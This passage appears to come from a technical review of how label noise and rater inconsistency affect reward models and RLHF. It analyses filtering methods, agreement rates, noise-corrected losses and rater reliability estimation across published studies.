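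| Simulated rater | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks each clip with its Bradley–Terry probability |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the clips' rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives later moments more weight |

The myopic rater multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step it comes before the end of the clip, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry more than half the total weight.

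Lee and colleagues tested two training methods, including PEBBLE, which first lets the policy explore widely so that the early clips show varied behavior. Both methods worked well with raters who skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged walking task, those raters were more useful than the oracle. The mistaken and stochastic raters, who sometimes gave wrong answers, often caused poor results.

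This looks worse than the result in the Atari follow-up, where error rates of up to 10% did little harm in most games. The tasks and training methods differ, and B-Pref's reward models use the plain Bradley–Terry formula without the allowance for random answers. That omission probably isn't the whole explanation, because label smoothing, a related technique that also discourages overconfident predictions, didn't help in B-Pref.

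### Filtering suspect labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and remove them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label may be a mistake if a partly trained reward model assigns it a very low probability. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to filter labels.

RIME sets its threshold from the labels it kept in the previous round. If the largest loss among them was 0.1, the reward model gave every one of those answers a probability of at least 90%. The opposite answers would have a probability of at most about 10%, and so a loss of at least 2.35. RIME keeps labels with a loss below that figure plus a safety margin, which narrows during training. It sets aside labels above the threshold, but if the reward model gives a recorded answer less than one chance in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on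 it.

A bad reward model may throw out good labels and then learn from what remains. RIME reduces this risk by training the reward model on a score for how unfamiliar each situation is, before any human feedback arrives. The score doesn't measure what people want, but it gives the model a better starting point than random settings.

In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to press a button from 20,000 comparisons, 30% of them wrong. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with RIME and 22% with PEBBLE. With only 10,000 comparisons, RIME's success rate was 39%, so filtering reduced but did not eliminate the need for more labels. Averaged over five error rates, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and matched it on the sixth.

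Cheng and colleagues then asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the one-legged robot to do backflips. The students gave 100 answers, nearly 40% of which contradicted an expert's scoring formula, but with RIME the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips.

Those errors can't have been like the random flips in the simulations. An answer with a random 40% chance of being wrong carries only 0.029 bits of information, so 100 of them carry about three bits, as much as three reliable yes-or-no answers. That seems far too little to teach a backflip. The students probably contradicted the formula mostly on close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm, or judged some clips by a reasonable standard that the formula didn't include.

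### Errors that follow a pattern

The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Li, Kethireddy and Das (*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained RIME with raters whose mistakes depended on what the clips showed. On a two-legged walking task with 40% of labels wrong, the policy averaged 120 points when the errors were random and 360 when they fell on clips with similar movements. Similar movements usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

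Errors did far more harm when they fell on pairs to which the reward model gave nearly equal scores. On a running task, again with 40% of labels wrong, the policy averaged 309 points with random errors and 2 with errors on these pairs. Two clips can have similar predicted scores because the model hasn't yet learned an important difference between them, and a wrong label then teaches it the reverse preference. The filter also misses such errors. If the model gives both clips a 50% chance, a wrong label has a loss of only 0.69, well below a threshold such as 2.35.

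Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels, under eight types of noise. RIME failed to be consistently best in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on the two-legged walking task and 56% on the four-legged one. Much of its apparent advantage therefore depended on errors being random.

An error rate can be misleading, as a test with an AI rater shows. A small vision-language model compared pictures of a cart balancing a pole and was wrong 46% of the time. The policy still learned from these comparisons, with an average score of −201, but it scored −2,237 with the same rate of random errors. Most of the AI rater's mistakes involved nearly identical images. Li and colleagues left tests with people to future work.

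### Do the gains hold with real people?

Studies with human raters often count an answer as wrong if it contradicts the task's built-in reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports contradiction rates of 60% and 55% in two sets of human labels for a robot hand that manipulates a pen, and calls this noise. But random answers would contradict the reward about half the time, so carelessness can only push the rate towards 50%. A rate of 60% suggests that the raters were judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked. If so, reversing every label would make the labels match the reward more often but misrepresent what the raters preferred.

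*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives direct evidence that people judge something other than the formula. Five volunteers compared clips with the true reward displayed above each one, and in some comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The displayed numbers were meant to help only with ambiguous pairs, but they may have shifted other answers towards the formula too, which would make human raters look more like simulated ones.

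The formula for turning rewards into preferences may also be wrong. Christiano's version assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. But a driver who starts near the finish and dawdles may collect more reward than one who starts far away and drives perfectly, and many people would prefer the second. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret, meaning how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones available, predicted people's choices better than total reward. The 2017 instructions had told Atari contractors to ignore how the player got into a situation and judge only what happened in the clip, which pushed them towards judging as the formula assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to train people to judge clips that way.

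Some gains have carried over to human raters in small studies, such as RIME's with five students. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants scored individual clips, and policies trained on their scores did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated scores. Unlike the simulated raters, the participants often gave different scores to clips with similar true rewards. Both studies are too small to show how the methods would perform with a large and varied group of raters.

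The evidence from crowdsourced labels is less encouraging. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a large collection of labels from people with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning, the kind of cheap feedback these methods should make usable. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, the benefit of choosing informative questions disappeared with crowdsourced labels. The pen-handling study attributes its method's weak results on human labels mainly to the labels themselves. The method's advantage over a rival also shrank when the researchers simulated error rates near 50%.

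Newer methods make different assumptions about why labels conflict. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another, and adds expert demonstrations. It outperformed a version of RIME that used the same demonstrations, but it still treats conflicting labels as errors to remove. *PrefMoE* (2026) instead combines several specialised reward models so that they can fit different patterns of preference. If 30% of annotators sincerely prefer a slow, careful robot, a filter that treats disagreement as error may discard their answers or even count them as votes for a fast one.

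## How much label noise a chatbot's reward model survives

A chatbot's answer has no hidden score to check a rater against, so researchers usually estimate label noise from how often people agree. Agreement is low in a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate part of the project, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The main collection contains about 140,000 comparisons.

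Bai and colleagues kept crowdworkers who wrote well, guessing that they would also judge well, and never filtered anyone by agreement. The researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. They suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

OpenAI reported higher figures for two projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank answers to general prompts.

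| Data | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with labellers | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |

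The gap between the companies is partly due to how they chose their raters. For the summaries, OpenAI showed new labellers which summary the researchers had picked and why, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the worst performers. That may be why labellers agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Near-ties that crowdworkers noticed don't explain Anthropic's low figure, because Bai and colleagues had already removed every comparison where crowdworkers marked the weakest preference.

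### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²,

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 63% implies an error rate of about 25%, or one wrong label in four. Agreement of 72–73% implies an error rate of 16–17%, and 77% implies 13%. Anthropic's 63% comes from only 320 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of about five points, which puts the error rate anywhere between 20% and 30%.

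The formula also gives both raters the same error rate, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a crowdworker. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers were wrong on 37% of pairs. If the researchers erred on 16% of pairs, as the agreement among OpenAI's researchers would imply, the crowdworkers erred on 31%.

Error rates vary between pairs too. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was more harmless, which implies error rates of 18% and 8%. Agreement on the summaries ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the pair. When error rates vary like this, the formula underestimates the average. If raters always judge half the pairs correctly and guess at random on the other half, they agree 75% of the time and the formula gives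 an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%.

Shared errors are a bigger problem, because raters who make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident, well-written falsehood, agree with each other and so look reliable. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, since few of them checked.

The summaries allow a rough test of whether people's errors are independent. In part of that data, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers all err independently on 17% of pairs, a majority of three labellers is wrong on about 7.5% and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If instead 44% of the pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, a single labeller would still agree with a researcher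 72% of the time, but taking a majority wouldn't raise that figure.

However, agreement rates can't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. The arithmetic would come out the same if nobody made mistakes and 17% of people preferred the less popular summary in each pair. Researchers at OpenAI agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights, though people can also give up a reasonable opinion after discussing it.

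The assumption that raters err independently fits Anthropic's data less well. The company's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is possible because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels. But if the crowdworkers' errors had all been random and the researchers erred 16% of the time, a model that learned the underlying rule would have agreed with the researchers on 84% of pairs. The largest model agreed with them on only a little over 63%. Either it had learned the rule poorly, or the crowdworkers and the researchers were applying different rules.

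### What random flips do to a score

Suppose that 80% of raters would prefer A to B on careful reflection, and that slips then reverse 20% of the recorded choices. A gets 0.80 × 0.80 of the votes from raters who preferred it and recorded their choice correctly, plus 0.20 × 0.20 from raters who preferred B and slipped. The total is 0.68. In general, if p is the true preference for A and f is the share of flipped labels,

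recorded preference = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (p − 0.5).

Flipped labels therefore pull every preference towards 50%. Here A's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, and the gap between the two scores falls from 1.39, which is ln(0.80/0.20), to 0.75, which is ln(0.68/0.32). But A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so shrinking the gap between scores doesn't reduce accuracy if there are enough ratings. A policy trained on the scores also depends on the size of the gap. In the idealized formula used earlier for tired raters, training multiplies the odds of producing A over B by e^(gap/λ). The table assumes that λ, the strength of the penalty on changing the policy, is 0.5 and that the policy was equally likely to produce either answer before training.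 The last column shows how many ratings of this pair are needed, relative to unflipped labels, to identify A as the favourite with the same statistical confidence.

| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for A | Score gap | Policy produces A | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 89% | 1.9× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 82% | 3.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 73% | 9.2× |
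| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 62% | 38.5× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | No number is enough |

Real training data rarely includes many labels for the same pair of responses. The reward model pools information from similar pairs instead, but the number of labels it needs still rises steeply as the share of flipped labels approaches one half.

### Two experiments with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped random labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to seven billion parameters on the results. They conclude that performance holds steady until 30–40% of labels are flipped. Their own figures for 30% flips show some loss:

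| Dataset | Share of peak accuracy kept at 30% flips |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (AI-generated preferences) | 93–95% |
| LMSYS (votes by chatbot users) | 92–95% |
| SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 85–94% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 79–93% |

These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves an accuracy of 55%, and the model has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% leaves 66.5%, a much smaller loss.

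Results were worst on Anthropic's data, probably because some of its labels were already wrong before the flips. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, flipping 30% at random raises the share of wrong labels to 40% rather than 55%, because some flips correct mistakes. The best result on this data came from a chat model whose developers had already trained it on part of the same dataset, so earlier exposure to the unflipped labels may explain some of its resilience.

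Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities bunched around 50% as they added flips, which the formula predicts. On UltraFeedback, where the original reward model had been overconfident, 30% flips cut the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. But good calibration doesn't prove that a reward model is useful, because a model that predicted 50% for every comparison would have no such gap. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was very well calibrated, meaning that it correctly predicted how often crowdworkers would choose an answer, including when they chose it by mistake.

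The second experiment measured the trained policy. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preference. They labelled pairs of summaries and chatbot replies with it, then corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They trained a smaller language model on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Finally, they used the large reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting version.

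Below 30% noise, each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Even at 45% noise, the policy beat its starting version more than half the time, but training on completely random labels made it worse.

The two results are compatible. Shen and colleagues counted how often the better answer got the higher score, which flipped labels rarely change, while Gao and colleagues measured a policy that depends on the size of the preference. In the idealized table, the chance of producing A falls by five, seven and nine points over the first three steps, in line with the gradual early decline. It falls by only 12 points in the last step, so the shrinking gap doesn't explain the full collapse. Much of the rest is probably due to the number of ratings needed, which quadruples between 30% and 40% noise and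 then grows without limit, while the dataset stays the same size.

The noise rates in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by definition, while Shen and colleagues added flips to human and AI labels that already contained errors. A dataset with 20% flips in Shen's experiment may therefore have more wrong labels than a dataset with 30% noise in Gao's experiment.

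Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from a slightly wrong scoring model. In the robot tasks, by contrast, errors on similar movements did much less harm than random ones. None of the three kinds of noise consistently favoured one type of answer, so the experiment didn't test a bias such as preferring confident falsehoods.

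### Flagging labels with several reward models

One remedy is to use a group of reward models to find labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the examples in a different order. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the score of the answer the rater rejected from the score of the one the rater chose, then averaged the result across the ten models.

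The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher in those pairs, even though they had trained on the opposite label. This happens to match the error rate implied by 63% agreement, but the two figures measure different things. A near-tie or an unusual but sincere choice can also produce a negative average, and a mistake that most raters share produces a positive one.

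To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair near zero, both replies asked a clarifying question of someone who wanted a running routine, and neither was much better than the other.

The researchers next sorted the data by average gap and trained new reward models on separate tenths. On held-out pairs, models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than chance, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. When the researchers reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, the same pairs became useful training data. This shows that those labels contradict the majority pattern, but the researchers had selected them for that, so the result is weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

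Results on the original held-out labels complicate the case for reversing labels. Reward models trained without label correction predicted those human choices better than models trained with it, though the corrected models were steadier on pairs relabelled by GPT-4. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the first result to overfitting to noise. But a model can't predict random errors on pairs it has never seen, so the uncorrected models had probably learned something repeatable about the raters, whether a bias or a real preference.

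GPT-4 still rated the policies trained on the corrected reward models as better. The advantage was clear for harmful prompts and less clear for ordinary requests. Training was also more stable, without the sudden late changes in the policy that the uncorrected reward model produced.

Deleting doubtful labels has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality. This helped when errors fell mostly on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Their filter also relied on the same large reward model that defined the right answers, and no such model exists in practice. With real labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to drop. Leaving out labellers with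 low agreement rates didn't help either.

### Losses that allow for errors

Other methods keep every label and change how much the reward model learns from it. Label smoothing treats each choice as slightly uncertain. If P is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α) ln P − α ln(1 − P),

where α is a small number such as 0.1. For a single label, the best prediction is now 90% instead of 100%, so the reward model has no reason to push the scores ever further apart. But smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips. It shrinks preferences further, turning the recorded 68% in the earlier example into 64%.

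A more selective version sets the uncertainty separately for each pair. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an existing method that might use a target of 95% when the rater called an answer significantly better and 65% when they called it negligibly better. They call such numbers arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between the levels from the data. This uses the rater's stated strength of preference, but it can't detect a rater who is confidently wrong.

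A noise-corrected loss tries to recover the original preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, published in July, propose

loss = −ln[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)], with a = η / (1 − η),

where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and η is the assumed share of flipped labels. With η at zero this is the ordinary loss. With η at 20%, it fits a recorded preference of 68% by setting the underlying preference to (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 80%, which undoes the shrinkage exactly.

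This is the same formula Christiano and colleagues used to allow for random answers, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Their allowance corresponds to an η of 5%. The newer paper adds an analysis of the formula's properties, a version for DPO, and tests on language models.

Like that allowance, the correction limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the reward model. Suppose a rater chose an answer that the model scores four points below the other. Under the ordinary loss, the label pushes the scores with a force of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Under the corrected loss with η at 20%, the force is 0.05. This helps if the rater made a mistake, but if the reward model is wrong, the labels that could correct it have almost no effect.

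Anthropic's reward model made errors of this kind. In comparing two replies to a question about US presidential elections, it strongly preferred a polished answer with subtle mistakes to one that admitted ignorance. Its three most confident errors on one test all had this form. An ensemble of similar models and the corrected loss would both treat a careful rater's vote for the honest reply as noise.

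Wang, Liu and colleagues tested reward models by having a language model write 20 answers to each prompt and letting the reward model pick the best. GPT-5 then compared that answer with the language model's default one. The table shows the win rates, averaged over dialogue and summarisation data with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped:

| Reward model's loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
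| Ordinary | 75.5% | 63.9% |
| Label smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Earlier correction that needs a known noise rate | 75.7% | 65.9% |
| New corrected loss | 79.4% | 70.1% |

The corrected loss produced its largest gains under heavy noise. On the dialogue data with 40% of the labels flipped, it raised the Qwen reward model's win rate from 44% to 58%. Without added flips, the Llama model gained 1.4 points on dialogue and 3.4 on summaries. On a third dataset with larger models, the corrected loss gained 3.6 and 10.3 points, while label smoothing did slightly worse than the ordinary loss.

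The version for DPO raised the average win rate from 71% to 86% with Llama and from 66% to 79% with Qwen. An existing robust method already reached 85% and 77%, and it did better than the new version by nearly six points on Llama's summaries when 40% of the labels were flipped.

Nobody knows the true noise rate, so engineers have to choose η. The paper proves that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that every pair has one right answer, which every rater would choose if there were no noise. Suppose instead that the labels contain no errors and people are split 80 to 20. With η at 20%, the corrected preference is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 100%. The loss then treats the preference as unanimous, and training pushes the two scores apart without limit.

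### Estimating each rater's reliability

If several people have rated the same pairs, an engineer can estimate how reliable each of them is. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene on estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It alternates between guessing the answers and grading the raters:

1. Guess the right label for each pair, for example by majority vote.
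2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each label when A is better, when B is better, and when the two are equal.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

One good rater can outvote two weak ones. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B, and ties aren't allowed. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Starting from even odds, the probability that A is better is therefore 80%.

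In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also published in July, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two datasets with several ratings per pair, then gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. The weighting is mild, since in the basic setting a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50.

The table shows their tests with DPO and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. Each figure is a win rate against a version of GPT-4, and the first benchmark adjusts for answer length.

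| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident ratings | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain evidently came from estimating reliability. On Arena-Hard, though, removing the least confident ratings achieved about half the gain without any model of the raters. The results also varied between training methods. With a stronger Qwen model, the full method lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score by about one point but raised SimPO's AlpacaEval score from 73% to 80%.

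Some of the largest improvements were recoveries from training that had made the model worse. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 32% to 12%, and the reliability method brought it back to 26%, still below the untrained model. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on for six positions. The method can't measure a person's reliability from such data, so those gains must come from something else, such as differences between the positions or the removal of doubtful pairs.

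Even with real identities, the reliability estimates need many ratings per person. The average reliability score on MultiPref was 0.65. Huang, Zong and colleagues found that most scores below 0.4 belonged to people who had rated very few pairs, so those people may have been competent despite their low scores.

### Minority views counted as errors

The reliability method also changed which pairs the policy learned from, because DPO needs a preferred response in each pair and training leaves out ties. Compared with counting all raters equally, the new estimates raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang, Zong and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous pairs that would have confused the model. But people may also split evenly on a pair because they want different things, and deleting the pair removes the evidence of that difference.

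Stiennon and colleagues give an example of two summaries that divided their labellers. The original text was by a woman planning a wedding, who was anxious about dress shopping without her mother and was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both topics but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. They could have disagreed without anyone making a mistake, since some people care more about coverage and others about accuracy.

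A method that assumes one right answer will misinterpret the votes of people with a consistent minority taste. A rater who values brevity might choose the shorter answer 80% of the time on pairs where the longer one is more popular. The Dawid–Skene method estimates that this rater picks answer B on 80% of the pairs where answer A is "right" and on 20% of those where B is. It then treats each of their votes for B as evidence for A, multiplying A's odds by four, even though the rater sincerely prefers B.

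Before discarding low-scoring raters, an engineer can check whether they agree with one another. Two careless raters who are each wrong 40% of the time agree on 52% of pairs, barely more than chance, while two who share a preference for brevity and follow it 80% of the time agree on 68%. High agreement among low scorers suggests a shared taste or a shared misunderstanding of the instructions, and asking them to explain a few choices could show which. The check requires several ratings of the same pair and a record of who gave each one, but OpenAI collected only one rating for most of its summary comparisons.

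## Raters who contradict themselves without noticing

Measuring a rater's self-consistency requires repeated items, and most preference datasets contain almost none, because a repeat costs as much as a new rating. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two public datasets for pairs of items so similar that one person should have scored them about the same.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. A participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four replies from different models, and placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the model that had scored highest, and at each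 later turn the participant scored two replies from that model. Kirk and colleagues accepted that a slider adds some noise to a person's ratings because using one takes more thought than picking the best reply.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Nobody saw a prompt twice, but some of the prompts were closely related. A language model had written them in families of eleven, each running from harmless to plainly harmful, and the final selection could include two from the same family.

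### Finding near-repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were 15 or more points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

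Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, whether the raters are careful or careless. The size of the largest differences is therefore more informative than the percentage of pairs above the threshold.

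Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the rest, the person had scored two different replies, and one may have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical replies received similar scores, so the rate of inconsistency on true repeats is unknown. They also say that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is surprising given the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent, which probably includes different models' replies to the same prompt.

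The PluriHarms result rests on seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher, such as the more graphic of two requests for a story about children tormenting a cat. By the definitions in their appendix, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, as expected, yet those cases count towards the 240. Leaving them out reduces the rate from 36% to 20%.

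The three equivalent pairs give the clearest evidence:

| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The first asked how to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and the second asked how to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might take the second for a question about running a power station.

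Averaging helps with only one of the last two pairs. On the app prompts, large swings in both directions cancelled out, and the averages were one point apart. On the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and recruiting more raters of the same kind wouldn't remove that difference.

### Four kinds of contradiction

In PRISM, one annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Each time, the prompt was "Hello". To explain such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to those with the same prompt, reply and model, which left 44, and sorted them into four categories:

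| Category | What has happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | The greeting | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater has misread the reply or the task | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
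| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. Constructed preferences are more informative. The same person could find the reply about Kanye West fair on one reading and evasive on another, and both reactions would reflect something they value.

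Each category calls for a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the instructions behind measurement artifacts, and train on the rest. But nobody can see which category a rating belongs to, so the researchers inferred it largely from the content. They reasoned that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so they classified all 18 contradictions on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 on opinions, values or writing tasks. They cite this strong association between content and category as support for the categories, but it is largely a result of using content to assign them.

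The greeting's scores could have other explanations. A rater might give it 100 because nothing is wrong with it, 50 because it is unremarkable and 10 because it contains no information. Their opinion of the greeting would be the same each time, but they would be interpreting the slider differently. A rater could also move the slider to the wrong place by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues recognised such slips only when the reply was an obvious failure, so they would have counted a slip on a good reply as a non-attitude.

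Not all 44 cases show a change over time, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them that way. One annotator thanked a model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies that mentioned "better investing your money". The two replies almost certainly appeared together, because PRISM showed two replies from one model at every turn after the first, and such a specific reply is very unlikely to recur word for word in another conversation. The annotator may not have noticed that the replies were identical, or may have felt obliged to pick a winner.

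### Less consistent or more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent raters affect the verdict of a group. PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so they used a substitute. They sorted the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of their scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of their scores.

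A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of the raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive, not just noisier.

However, a rater can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so a rater who notices the differences should give varied scores within a theme. Suppose a strict rater scores five prompts about child harm 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If each rater's scores across all themes have a variance of 900, the strict rater's ratio is 0.02 and the lenient rater's is 0.89. Yet the lenient rater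 may have judged all five prompts carefully, and the strict rater may have reacted to the subject without reading closely. In that case, removing raters with high ratios would mostly remove lenient ones.

To test the effect of filtering out raters, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives a lower figure for this, 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, when only the more consistent half voted. The verdict changed on 11 prompts when only the less consistent half voted. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

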